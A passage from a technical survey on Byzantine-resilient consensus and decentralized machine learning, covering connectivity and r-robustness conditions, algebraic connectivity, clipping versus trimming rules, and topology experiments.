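Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, explains the lower bound with four nodes. Two of them, x and y, can reach each other only through u and w. If u is Byzantine, it can alter everything it passes between x and y, so that they always see different values. Even if x and y knew that either u or w was Byzantine, they could not tell which. The same argument applies to larger networks that can be split by removing at most 2f nodes. The removed nodes can be divided into two groups of at most f, which correspond to u and w, and the two sides of the network correspond to x and y.

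A connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough because any two nodes are then joined by at least 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate node. An honest sender sends one copy of its value along each route. At most f routes contain a Byzantine node, so at least f + 1 copies arrive unaltered and at most f arrive altered. The receiver accepts a value that arrives by f + 1 of these routes. This replaces the missing direct links, so the nodes can run an algorithm designed for a complete network, provided that n > 3f. Dolev shows that the nodes need not know the shape of the network if they have a list of its members and each relay adds to a message the name of the neighbour that sent it.

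These two conditions are enough to determine whether consensus is possible when every link works in both directions, but *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) notes that they are not enough for networks with one-way links.

With signatures, a connectivity of f + 1 is enough for the nodes to distribute their values reliably. Removing any f Byzantine nodes then leaves an all-honest route between any two honest nodes. One such route suffices because a Byzantine relay can withhold a signed message but cannot alter it. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, describe signed algorithms for complete networks and say that these extend to incomplete ones with more rounds and messages. A ring has a connectivity of 2, so with signatures it tolerates one Byzantine node but not two. As in a complete network, the nodes also need an honest majority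 for their result to reflect the honest inputs.

Forwarding uses a lot of bandwidth in training, where each message may be a whole model. He et al. also object that signatures require every participant to have a unique identity known to all the others, which they consider unrealistic in a general network. Most serverless training methods forward nothing, so connectivity is the wrong measure of how many adversaries they tolerate.

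### When nodes use only their neighbours' latest values

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, determine exactly which networks allow agreement without forwarding. In each round, a node computes its new value only from its current value and the values its neighbours have just sent. The new value must lie within the range of the honest nodes' current values.

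Their condition concerns every way of dividing the nodes into four groups, F, L, C and R. F contains at most f nodes, L and R each contain at least one, and F and C may be empty. For every such division, at least one of these statements must be true:

- some node in L has incoming links from at least f + 1 nodes in C and R together, or
- some node in R has incoming links from at least f + 1 nodes in L and C together.

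To see why, suppose both statements are false for some division. Give the nodes in L the value 0, those in R the value 1, and those in C values in between. The nodes in F are Byzantine, and they send −1 to L and 2 to R.

1. A node in L receives values above 0 from at most f nodes and values below 0 from at most f nodes.
2. If the senders of the low values are Byzantine, the honest values are all at least 0, so the node must not go below 0.
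3. If the senders of the high values are Byzantine, the honest values are all at most 0, so the node must not go above 0.
4. The node cannot tell which case is real, so it has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, the nodes in R stay at 1.

The values in C also stay between 0 and 1, so the same conditions hold in the next round and L and R never agree.

The argument still works if F is empty, because a node that prepares for f Byzantine neighbours must allow for them even when there are none. On the ring of six, let L be the nodes that hold 0 and R the nodes that hold 1. No node has more than one link to the other half, but f = 1 requires two. So no rule of this kind can avoid the freeze, whether or not it uses the median of three.

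The condition implies that n exceeds 3f and, when f is above zero, that every node has at least 2f + 1 incoming links. With only 2f links, a node could receive f values above its own and f below, and would have to ignore all of them.

Having enough links does not guarantee that the honest nodes agree, as an example with seven nodes and f = 2 shows. The nodes are numbered 0 to 6 around a circle, and each sends its value to the next five. Every node therefore receives five values, which is exactly 2f + 1. Nodes 5 and 6 are Byzantine, nodes 0 and 2 hold the value 0, and nodes 1, 3 and 4 hold the value 1. The Byzantine nodes send −100 to nodes 0 and 2, and 100 to the others. Node 0 receives −100, −100, 0, 1 and 1. It discards the two lowest and the two highest, which leaves 0, so its value does not change. The same calculation keeps node 2 at 0 and nodes 1, 3 and 4 at 1. A complete network of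 seven nodes would tolerate f = 2, and this network has only one fewer incoming link per node.

Vaidya and colleagues also prove that their condition is sufficient. Each node discards the f highest and the f lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. Whenever the honest values differ, information from one group of honest nodes eventually spreads to all the others, and the range of honest values shrinks. If this takes l rounds and each retained value has a weight of at least α, the range is multiplied by at most

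1 − α^l / 2

over those l rounds. The bound can be extremely weak. For f = 1, α is at most ½, and with 100 nodes l can be as large as 98 in the worst case, so the guaranteed reduction over 98 rounds could be less than one part in 10²⁹. The theorem establishes that the nodes eventually agree, but it doesn't promise that this happens in a useful time.

If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, this kind of algorithm needs more links and more nodes. The condition requires 2f + 1 links instead of f + 1, each node needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links, and n must exceed 5f.

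### Two well-connected groups that freeze

High connectivity doesn't prevent the freeze. Suppose a network has two groups of four nodes, and each node is linked to every other node in its group and to one partner in the other group. An attacker would have to remove at least four nodes to split this network, so its connectivity is 4, which is more than the 3 that forwarding with unsigned messages needs for f = 1.

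If one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, each node receives three values equal to its own and one different value from its partner. A node that discards the most extreme value on each side discards its partner's value, so neither group ever changes, again without any adversary. The median and Krum have the same effect because four of the five values each node combines, including its own, are equal.

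The problem gets worse with size. Two groups of 50 nodes, with one link per node between the groups, have a connectivity of 50. If nodes forward each other's messages, this network tolerates 24 Byzantine nodes even without signatures. But having each node discard just the highest and lowest values it receives is enough to keep the two groups from reaching agreement.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, use a version of this example with two links per node between the groups to argue that local methods need a different measure from connectivity. They study a form of local trimming in which each node

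1. receives its neighbours' values and compares them with its own,
2. discards the f highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than f, and does the same below, and
3. averages what remains with its own value.

Their measure is called r-robustness. A group of nodes is r-reachable if at least one of its members has at least r neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups with no nodes in common, at least one group is r-reachable. In the example with two groups of 50, each group has 50 links to the outside, but no single node has more than one, so the network is not even 2-robust.

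With local trimming, the honest nodes reach agreement from any starting values exactly when the network among them is (f + 1)-robust. In such a network, for any two groups of honest nodes, at least one node has f + 1 honest neighbours outside its own group, too many for it to discard them all. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this as new information penetrating at least one of any two groups. LeBlanc and colleagues treat their result as Vaidya's condition restated in terms of robustness.

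Nobody knows in advance which nodes are Byzantine, so a designer may prefer a condition on the whole network. A (2f + 1)-robust network is sufficient, because losing up to f Byzantine neighbours per node reduces the robustness by at most f. A complete network of m nodes is ⌈m/2⌉-robust (m/2, rounded up), which is the maximum possible. In a complete network of n nodes, the n − f honest nodes therefore meet the exact condition if ⌈(n − f)/2⌉ ≥ f + 1, which is equivalent to the familiar limit n > 3f.

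In a network where every node has exactly three links, local trimming with f = 1 nearly always fails. Any such network with more than six nodes contains two separate loops. Each node in a loop has two neighbours inside it and at most one outside, so one loop can stay at 0 and the other at 1. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that local trimming is not guaranteed to reach agreement on such networks.

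Another example, from Vaidya and colleagues, is the hypercube. Its nodes have binary addresses, and two nodes share a link if their addresses differ in exactly one digit. With ten-digit addresses, the hypercube has 1,024 nodes, each with ten neighbours, and its connectivity is 10. But if we divide the nodes by their first digit, each node has only one link to the other half.

Sparse networks can pass the test if their links are in the right places. Suppose three hubs are linked to each other and to all of the other 97 nodes, which have no other links. This network has 294 links, while a complete network has 4,950. Vaidya and colleagues state that networks of this type satisfy their condition, here with f = 1. The Byzantine node may even be one of the hubs.

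The table gives the largest f for which each network can guarantee agreement when messages arrive on time. The values for signed messages also require an honest majority.

| Network | Connectivity | Forwarding, signed | Forwarding, unsigned | Local trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 1,000, five neighbours on each side | 10 | 9 | 4 | at most 3 |
| Two groups of 50, one link per node between them | 50 | 49 | 24 | 0 |
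| Hypercube of 1,024 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Three hubs and 97 others | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete network of 100 | 99 | 49 | 33 | 33 |

Checking a large network for r-robustness is hard. The direct method examines every pair of separate groups, which means 3,025 pairs for eight nodes and about 1.7 billion for 20. The problem is coNP-complete, according to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Building a robust network is easier than testing one. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new node has incoming links from any r or more existing nodes.

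Even in a sufficiently robust network, local trimming guarantees only approximate agreement, so the common value may be far from the honest mean. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes in which the node with the most links was an adversary. With plain averaging, the adversary drove the other nodes outside their original range and kept them from agreeing. With local trimming the other nodes agreed, but the adversary could have steered them to any value between 0 and 1 by keeping its own value fixed there.

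### In total or per neighbourhood

In a complete network, a limit on the total number of Byzantine nodes also limits how many of them each node receives values from, but this may not hold in a sparse network. He and colleagues call the total share of Byzantine nodes irrelevant. Like Gaucher and colleagues, they instead measure the weight of the Byzantine links around each honest node.

Local trimming can work under either a total or a local bound on Byzantine nodes. A total bound allows at most f in the whole network, while a local bound allows at most f among each honest node's neighbours. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), (2f + 1)-robustness is sufficient in both cases. A local bound allows many more Byzantine nodes in total if they are spread out. LeBlanc and colleagues also consider a bound on the fraction of each node's neighbours that are Byzantine,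 which suits networks where some nodes have many more links than others.

Random placement does not spread Byzantine nodes evenly. Suppose 20 per cent of the nodes in a large network are Byzantine and each node has ten neighbours. An honest node then has two Byzantine neighbours on average, but the number varies. The probability of having four or more, which is over a third of ten, is

1 − (0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 + 0.201) ≈ 0.12

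where the four numbers in brackets are the binomial probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 or 3. About 12 per cent of the honest nodes therefore have more than a third Byzantine neighbours, even though the overall share is only a fifth. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Byzantine share of all nodes | Honest nodes with 4 or more of 10 | Honest nodes with 6 or more of 10 |
|---|---|---|
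| 5% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 35% | 4.7% |

Larger neighbourhoods reduce the variation. When each node has 100 neighbours and 20 per cent of all nodes are Byzantine, fewer than 0.1 per cent of honest nodes have a neighbourhood that is more than a third Byzantine.

A node that discards three values from each end has no protection against four Byzantine neighbours. If they all send the same huge number, one copy survives the trimming, and the attackers can make the node's average as large as they like. The node then passes this average to its honest neighbours. If such nodes are also counted as unreliable, the unreliable share rises from 20 per cent to about 30 in the first round. At 30 per cent, about a third of the honest nodes have four or more unreliable neighbours, so the damage can keep spreading.

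The designer could instead set f = 4, which would leave fewer honest nodes unprotected, since only 3.3 per cent have five or more Byzantine neighbours. But each node would discard up to eight of its ten incoming values, and any two groups of honest nodes could freeze if every member had at most four honest neighbours outside its own group.

Attackers who choose their positions can do much more damage than attackers placed at random. In a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, 200 Byzantine nodes have 2,000 links between them. If those links all go to honest nodes and are spread evenly, each of the 800 honest nodes has two or three Byzantine neighbours. Random placement gives about 97 honest nodes four or more. If the attackers can concentrate their links so that each targeted node has exactly four, they reach 500 honest nodes, though how close they can get to that number depends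 on the network. Gaucher and colleagues note that the same network can satisfy their condition for robustness when the Byzantine nodes are well spread and fail it when an adversary picks their positions.

The best positions for an attacker are often those that connect different parts of the network. In one example from LeBlanc and colleagues, one node in each of two groups has three neighbours outside its group, and every other node has at most two. With f = 2, only those two nodes could carry information between the groups. If both are adversaries and keep their starting values, the groups never agree. The adversaries send the same value to every neighbour, so even a ban on equivocation would not stop them.

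He and colleagues show that a single well-placed node can mislead every algorithm if participants do not know in advance who belongs to the network. Suppose two groups of 50 honest nodes have all possible links within each group but only one link between them. One Byzantine node has a link to each group, which makes two links out of 2,453. The first group holds 0, and there are two possible situations:

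- The second group also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to be the entrance to another group of 50 that holds 1. The honest mean is 0.
- The second group holds 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to be the entrance to another group that holds 0. The honest mean is 0.5.

In both situations, the first group appears to have one neighbouring group that holds 0 and another that holds 1. Whatever value its nodes settle on is at least 0.25 away from the honest mean in one of the two situations, although 100 of the 101 participants are honest.

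## Bottlenecks: when honest nodes mix too slowly

A network's r-robustness determines only whether honest nodes agree under local trimming. How long they take and how far their common value lies from the honest mean depend on how fast values spread among them. The algebraic connectivity μ2 measures that speed and also limits how many Byzantine neighbours a node can be guaranteed to tolerate.

### How μ2 measures mixing

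The gossip update for all nodes at once is x ← x − ηWx, where x lists the nodes' values and W is the network's Laplacian matrix. Row i of W has the total weight of node i's links on the diagonal, −w_ij in the column of each neighbour j, and zeros elsewhere. In the examples below, every link has weight 1 unless stated otherwise.

For three nodes in a line, the rows of W are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If the nodes hold 1, 0 and −1, multiplying by W gives 1, 0 and −1 again, so each round of gossip multiplies these values by 1 − η. If they hold 1, −2 and 1, multiplying by W gives 3, −6 and 3, so each round multiplies the values by 1 − 3η. These two patterns are eigenvectors of W, with eigenvalues 1 and 3. The third eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is the pattern in which all nodes agree, which gossip leaves unchanged.

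The smallest eigenvalue above zero, μ2, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. The largest, μ_max, limits the step size η, because a step of at most 1/μ_max cannot overshoot. With η = 1/3, the second pattern vanishes in one round, while the first shrinks by only a third.

In a complete network of m honest nodes, the differences between a node's value and the others add up to m times its difference from the mean. Every nonzero eigenvalue is therefore m, so μ2 = m, and with η = 1/m all nodes reach the mean in one round. In a ring of ten nodes with one Byzantine node, the nine honest nodes form a line, for which μ2 = 2 − 2cos(π/9), or about 0.12, and μ_max is about 3.88. With η = 1/μ_max, the slowest pattern shrinks by about 3 per cent per round and takes about 22 rounds to halve.

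Bottlenecks are easier to find with an equivalent definition of μ2. For any node values that average zero and are not all equal, divide the sum of squared differences across all links by the sum of squared values; μ2 is the smallest ratio that any such values can produce. When two groups of 50 have one link per node between them, and one group holds +1 and the other −1, only the 50 links between the groups contribute. Each has a squared difference of 4, so the ratio is 200/100 = 2. This is the smallest ratio possible for this network, so its μ2 is only 2, although its connectivity is 50. In a complete network of 100 nodes, the same values differ across 2,500 links and the ratio is 100.

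### Why averaging neighbours gives a biased mean

Suppose a hub holds 1 and the six nodes linked to it hold 0. All seven are honest, so the correct average is 1/7, or about 0.14. If every node weights its inputs equally, the hub has 7/19 of the long-run influence, and the nodes settle on about 0.37. A robust average has the same bias if it is meant to approximate the equally weighted mean of the honest inputs, as the rules designed for a server are.

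*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that this bias remains even if a rule removes all Byzantine influence. In its example, node i has the loss ½‖x − z_i‖², and training settles on p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + …, where p_i is the long-run influence of node i. This sum equals the honest mean for all possible data only if every node has the same influence.

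Equal influence requires a doubly stochastic mixing matrix. Each row of a mixing matrix contains the weights that one node gives to its inputs, and these always add up to 1. In a doubly stochastic matrix, each column also adds up to 1, so every node's value receives a total weight of 1. In the hub example, the hub's column adds up to 1/7 + 6/2, or about 3.1. Methods that correct for unequal influence need extra messages, which Wu and colleagues say make it harder to defend against attacks.

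Wu and colleagues propose iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which starts from doubly stochastic weights. A node computes the weighted average of the values it has and discards the neighbour's value farthest from that average. It does this once for each Byzantine neighbour it expects. Sources disagree on whether this avoids the bias. Wu and colleagues list IOS as doubly stochastic, but *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) states that only the rows are guaranteed to add up to 1, for both IOS and the trimmed mean.

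Ordinary gossip has no such bias. A link moves the nodes at its two ends by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the total never changes, and the nodes in the hub example settle on 0.14. Gaucher and colleagues keep this form and make only the sum robust:

x_i ← x_i + η · F(x_j − x_i, for all neighbours j)

The function F should return approximately the sum of the honest differences. With unit weights and at most b Byzantine neighbours, Gaucher and colleagues require that, for every group S that leaves out at most b of the neighbours,

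‖F − sum of the differences in S‖² ≤ ρ · b · (sum of their squared lengths)

where ρ is a constant that depends on the rule. The robustness coefficient κ compares the error with how far the honest inputs differ from each other. Here the comparison is with how far they differ from the node's own value, which the node can trust. If all honest neighbours hold the same value as the node, the bound is zero and the Byzantine neighbours cannot move it.

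### Clipping instead of trimming

One candidate for F removes the b longest differences and adds up the rest. Gaucher and colleagues propose a practical clipping rule instead. It shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that one's length, then adds them all up.

Suppose b = 1 and a node at 1.0 has three honest neighbours at 0.95, 1.1 and 1.3. The honest differences are −0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.35. A Byzantine neighbour that sends 100 adds a difference of 99. Trimming removes this difference and returns 0.35, while clipping shortens it to 0.3 and returns 0.65.

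The attacker does better against trimming by sending 0.71, which gives a difference of −0.29. Trimming then removes the honest 0.3, because it is the largest in magnitude, and keeps the attacker's −0.29. The result is −0.24, so the node moves in the wrong direction. Clipping shortens the 0.3 to 0.29 and returns 0.05. Its error is 0.30, about half of the 0.59 for trimming.

The proof for clipping explains why the threshold uses 2b.

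1. Among the 2b longest differences, at most b are Byzantine, so at least b are honest.
2. After clipping, the Byzantine differences add at most b times the threshold to the error.
3. Each clipped honest difference loses only the part above the threshold. Since at least b honest differences are in the clipped group, the total error is at most the sum of their original lengths.
4. At most 2b honest differences are in this group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error is at most 2b times the sum of all squared honest lengths, which gives ρ = 2.

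The same kind of argument gives ρ = 4 for trimming. Clipping could reach ρ = 1 if a node could choose a threshold that clipped exactly b honest differences, but the node would need to know which neighbours are honest.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that one round brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their starting mean whenever 2ρb is below the μ2 of the honest network. This condition is 4b < μ2 for clipping and 8b < μ2 for trimming. If messages can be late and a node proceeds without up to b of them, ρ doubles in the basic proof, so the condition for clipping becomes 8b < μ2.

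Nodes can still freeze under both rules, as they do under local trimming. In the network with two groups of 50 and one link per node between them, suppose every node in one group holds 0 and every node in the other holds 1. Each node then differs by 0 from its 49 neighbors in its own group and by 1 from its neighbor in the other. With b = 1, the clipping rule shortens every difference to at most the length of the second-longest, which is zero, so no node moves. This is consistent with the theorem, because μ2 is 2 and 4b is 4.

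Clipping can also shift the honest nodes' mean. If two linked honest nodes use different thresholds, one may move by 0.3 while the other moves 0.2 in the opposite direction. With a common threshold the two moves cancel, but clipping still slows the mixing. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) notes that if clipping leaves at least a fraction c of every difference between linked honest nodes, the guaranteed mixing speed falls to c times its value without clipping.

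### When 2b reaches μ2

Gaucher and colleagues also prove an upper limit for all algorithms. They call an algorithm robust on a network if it always brings the honest nodes closer, in mean squared distance, to their starting mean. Their theorem covers all networks in which the Byzantine neighbours of any honest node have total weight at most b, and μ2 among the honest nodes is at least a given value. If 2b is equal to or greater than that value, no algorithm is robust on all of these networks, however many honest neighbours each node is required to have.

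The proof uses three groups, A, B and C, each with m nodes. Every node is linked to all others in its own group and to k nodes in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, and the honest nodes may know this but not which group it is.

1. Suppose all nodes in A hold 0, B reports 0 and C reports 1. If C is Byzantine, all honest nodes already hold the honest mean, so A must stay at 0.
2. If B is Byzantine instead, A receives the same messages. It must therefore stay at 0 whenever one of the other groups reports 0 and the other reports 1.
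3. Now suppose that A holds 0, B holds 1 and C is Byzantine. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. By step 2, A stays at 0, and by the same reasoning B stays at 1. No node has come closer to the honest mean of 0.5.

Each honest node has k Byzantine neighbours, so b = k. To find μ2, let one honest group hold +1 and the other −1. Each of the m·k links between the groups contributes 4, for a total of 4mk, and the squared values add up to 2m, so m cancels out and the ratio is 2k. Gaucher and colleagues verify that no other choice of values gives a smaller ratio, so μ2 = 2k = 2b. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, but the honest nodes still cannot make progress.

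This construction takes the impossibility proof for three nodes and replaces each node with a group, so a third of all nodes are Byzantine. It proves that having many honest neighbours is not enough, but it doesn't show that a tiny share of Byzantine nodes can defeat every algorithm. The example from He and colleagues, with one Byzantine node among 101, does show this for participants who don't know the network's membership.

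In a complete network with f Byzantine nodes, μ2 is n − f and b is f. The condition 2b < μ2 becomes 2f < n − f, or n > 3f, which is the familiar limit of one third. The practical clipping rule is guaranteed to work when 4f < n − f, or n > 5f, so it tolerates any Byzantine share below one fifth. With 100 nodes, the two limits are 33 and 19 Byzantine nodes.

The table compares several honest networks, to which the Byzantine nodes are added.

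| Honest network | μ2 | Largest whole b with 2b < μ2 | Largest whole b with 4b < μ2 (clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 100 nodes | 100 | 49 | 24 |
| Two groups of 50, ten links per node between them | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two groups of 50, one link per node between them | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypercube of 1,024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Line of nine | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the ring of ten with one Byzantine node. The two honest nodes next to it have b = 1, so 2b is 2, about 17 times the μ2 of 0.12. The clipping rule would need 4 to be below 0.12. Scaling all link weights does not help, because b and μ2 scale by the same factor. A shorter ring doesn't help either, because its honest nodes still form a line, and the μ2 of a line is never above 2. With b = 1, the clipping rule freezes on the ring of six that holds 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, as the median of three does.

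Gaucher and colleagues point out that their theorem limits what anyone can guarantee from b and μ2 alone. A network with 2b ≥ μ2 does not necessarily fail, because a different property of the network might justify a higher b. For example, if one hub is Byzantine in the network with three hubs linked to each other and to 97 other nodes, the remaining honest network has a μ2 of 2. Every honest node has one Byzantine neighbour, so 2b equals μ2. Local trimming with f = 1 still guarantees agreement there, although not on the honest mean. Gaucher and colleagues leave open how μ2 relates to r-robustness.

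A designer also cannot calculate the μ2 of the honest network without knowing which nodes are Byzantine. With unit weights, removing a node lowers μ2 by at most 1, so subtracting f from the μ2 of the whole network gives a safe lower bound. For a ring of ten nodes with f = 1, the bound is 0.38 − 1 = −0.62, which is useless because μ2 is never negative.

### Agreeing on a value that has drifted

Below these limits, the honest nodes can still agree on the wrong value. With a server, all participants receive the same vector after one aggregation, so the attackers have one chance per round to bias it. Gossip needs many rounds to bring the nodes' values together, and the Byzantine nodes can shift the honest mean a little in each one.

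Gaucher and colleagues bound both effects. Let δ = 2ρb/μ2, which is 4b/μ2 for the clipping rule and must be below 1, and let q = μ2/μ_max. With η = 1/μ_max, each round multiplies the honest spread by at most 1 − q(1 − δ), so it shrinks to zero. In the same round, the honest mean can shift by a squared distance of up to qδ times the current spread. The shifts get smaller as the spread does, and their total is limited:

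(squared shift of the honest mean) ≤ 4δ / (q · (1 − δ)²) · (starting spread)

The next table gives this bound for the clipping rule with 100 honest nodes and b = 1. In the networks with two groups, the links between the groups follow the circular pattern from the proof above.

| Honest network | μ2 | δ | q | Bound on squared shift ÷ starting spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.17 |
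| Two groups, ten links per node between them | 20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| Two groups, five links | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 27 |
| Two groups, three links | 6 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 220 |

If the value in the last column is above 1, the guarantee allows the nodes to agree on a point farther from the starting mean, in mean squared distance, than they were at first. A single round of clipping is guaranteed to reduce this distance, but repeating it until the nodes agree is not. The values are upper bounds and are probably loose, because the proof adds up the largest possible shift in every round as if all the shifts pointed in the same direction.

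Drift of this kind also occurs outside training, such as when nodes use gossip to combine rankings. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), the honest nodes can reach consensus as long as they remain connected, but an adversary can shift the result whatever the shape of the network.

In training, the nodes also take gradient steps between gossip rounds, and differences in their data keep pulling their models apart. Let G² again be the bound on the spread of the honest gradients. Leaving out constants, the bound of Gaucher and colleagues on the squared gradient length that remains after long training is

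- G² / (q²(1 − δ)²) with one gossip round per gradient step, and
- about δG²/q with several gossip rounds per gradient step, if δ is not close to 1.

For q = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first bound is about 120G² and the second is about G². The improvement requires on the order of 1/(q(1 − δ)) gossip rounds per gradient step, which is about 11 here before logarithmic factors, and in each round nodes send whole models over every link. The honest models converge to each other in both cases, so close agreement between nodes does not show that training has succeeded.

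### How the earlier guarantees compare

He and colleagues had already used clipped differences in their ClippedGossip algorithm:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j w_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

where clip shortens a difference to the length τ_i if it is longer. The weights at each node, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. Nodes can set them by telling their neighbours how many links they have. The link between i and j then gets the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two numbers. A Byzantine node can lie about its number, but the honest node's own number limits how much weight it can gain.

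He et al. measure mixing by the spectral gap of the honest network. One round of honest gossip multiplies the nodes' distance from their mean by at most 1 minus the gap. They guarantee progress only if the weight b that each honest node gives its Byzantine neighbours is below a constant times the square of the gap. They consider a gap of 0.35 with 10 per cent Byzantine weight safe, and there b is about 0.8 times the squared gap. On the ring of ten, every link has a weight of 1/3, so b is 1/3. The gap is about 0.04, which makes b about 200 times the squared gap.

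He and colleagues stated that nobody could improve this condition, citing their example of one Byzantine node among 101, but that example doesn't show that the limit must depend on the square of the gap. Gaucher and colleagues later proved that the same algorithm, with the same choice of τ_i, works whenever 8b < μ2. With these weights, μ2 is at least as large as the gap. If the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the Byzantine weight allowed falls to a hundredth of its previous value under the older condition, but only to a tenth under a condition proportional to the gap.

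Both proofs assume an unrealistic choice of τ_i. The formula for it is

τ_i² = (1/b_i) · Σ w_ij · E‖x_i − x_j‖²

where the sum includes only honest neighbours, b_i is the weight of the Byzantine ones, and E denotes an expected value. A node that could calculate this would already know whom to ignore. He and colleagues use a different threshold in practice, based on a node's closest neighbours, but no proof covers it. The clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues needs only an upper bound on b.

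Wu and colleagues' condition has a different weakness. They measure how far a rule's output can lie from a weighted average of the honest inputs, relative to the distance of the farthest honest input from that average. With N honest nodes, this ratio must be below λ/(8√N), where λ measures connectivity and equals 1 in a complete network. In a complete network with 100 honest nodes, the ratio must therefore be below 0.0125. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, it is always above 1, so these rules never meet the condition. This is consistent with the fact that they can freeze even without adversaries.

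The factor √N weakens the guarantee as more honest nodes join. Gaucher and colleagues restate the condition as 8b√N ≤ μ2. The table shows how many Byzantine nodes each condition allows in a complete network.

| Honest nodes | 2b < μ2 (limit for guarantees) | 4b < μ2 (practical clipping) | 8b√N ≤ μ2 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 24 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4,999 | 2,499 | 12 |

With 10,000 honest nodes, the last condition allows only about 0.1 per cent of all nodes to be Byzantine. But this is a sufficient condition, so a rule such as IOS may well tolerate a larger share.

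The analysis by Wu and colleagues is still useful because it separates three sources of error. A rule may estimate a node's weighted average badly, give some nodes more influence than others, or fail to bring the nodes into agreement. Only the first of these also occurs when a central server does the aggregation.

### The factor of two that remains

When 2b < μ2 but 4b ≥ μ2, the theorem does not rule out a guarantee, but the practical clipping rule does not have one. In a complete network, this gap covers cases where between one fifth and one third of the nodes are Byzantine. A practical rule with ρ = 1 would close the gap, but Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether one exists. Honest nodes could achieve ρ = 1 on the network from their impossibility proof, because they know that exactly half of their neighbours in the other two groups are Byzantine, but nodes in ordinary networks do not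 have this information.

Gaucher et al. and He et al. also base their conditions on the honest node with the most Byzantine weight around it, although random placement can leave a few nodes with much more of this weight than the rest. He et al. believe that a weighted average over the honest nodes could replace this maximum, but they do not prove it.

Some later papers change the setting instead of narrowing the gap. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, object that guarantees for a fixed network depend on where the Byzantine nodes are. In their method, each node requests models from a new random set of nodes every round, so no permanent bottleneck can form. Every node must therefore be able to contact any other, which a ring or a network with limited physical links does not allow.

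*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed network but uses statistical tests to identify Byzantine neighbours and cut their links. If the tests succeed, no Byzantine values reach the honest nodes, so there is no drift to bound. The honest nodes must still be connected after the cuts. For random networks, the paper bounds the expected number of isolated nodes by roughly e^(log m − mp), where m is the number of nodes and p is the probability of a link between any two. With 100 nodes, the bound is about 0.005 for p = 0.1 but about 0.7 for p = 0.05, so a sparse network may isolate honest nodes even if every test is correct.

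## What experiments on different networks show

The proofs about bottlenecks hold for the worst possible attack, while experiments test only a few attacks. Experiments are still needed because a network that fails the proved conditions may work well in practice. Few studies vary the shape of the network. The main ones train small image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with at most 128 nodes, and several ran each learning test only once.

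### A bottleneck without adversaries

He and colleagues tested whether honest nodes also freeze in real training. They used two groups of ten nodes and no Byzantine nodes. They linked every pair of nodes within each group but put only one link between the groups. One group held MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, so a model that learns from only one group can recognise about half of the test images.

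Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent when the nodes used the geometric median, the trimmed mean or MOZI, an earlier filter for training without a central server. These rules treat the one model that arrives from the other group as an outlier and discard it. MOZI also tests neighbours' models on the node's own data, but this hardly helps here because a model trained only on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on 0 to 4. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging because it scales down a large difference between models but still uses it.

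He and colleagues then tried two fixes. The first added another link, placed at random, between the groups, which raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip became faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50 per cent. The second was bucketing, in which a node randomly pairs the models it has received, averages each pair and applies its rule to the averages. It raised the trimmed mean above 50 per cent, but the geometric median gained only one percentage point and MOZI almost nothing. With both fixes, every rule exceeded 50 per cent.

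In another test, on CIFAR-10, both groups had the same kind of data. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the average of the models within either group was more than 80 per cent accurate, but the average of all 20 models was less than 30 per cent. Each group had learned a good model, but the two were incompatible. Averaging the nodes' individual accuracies, a common way to report results, would not have revealed this.

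### Random positions and hubs

The result depends on where the adversaries are in the network. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) trained 128 nodes on MNIST, each with 250 images of its own. The honest nodes used Krum or the geometric median, and the Byzantine nodes sent random numbers as their model parameters.

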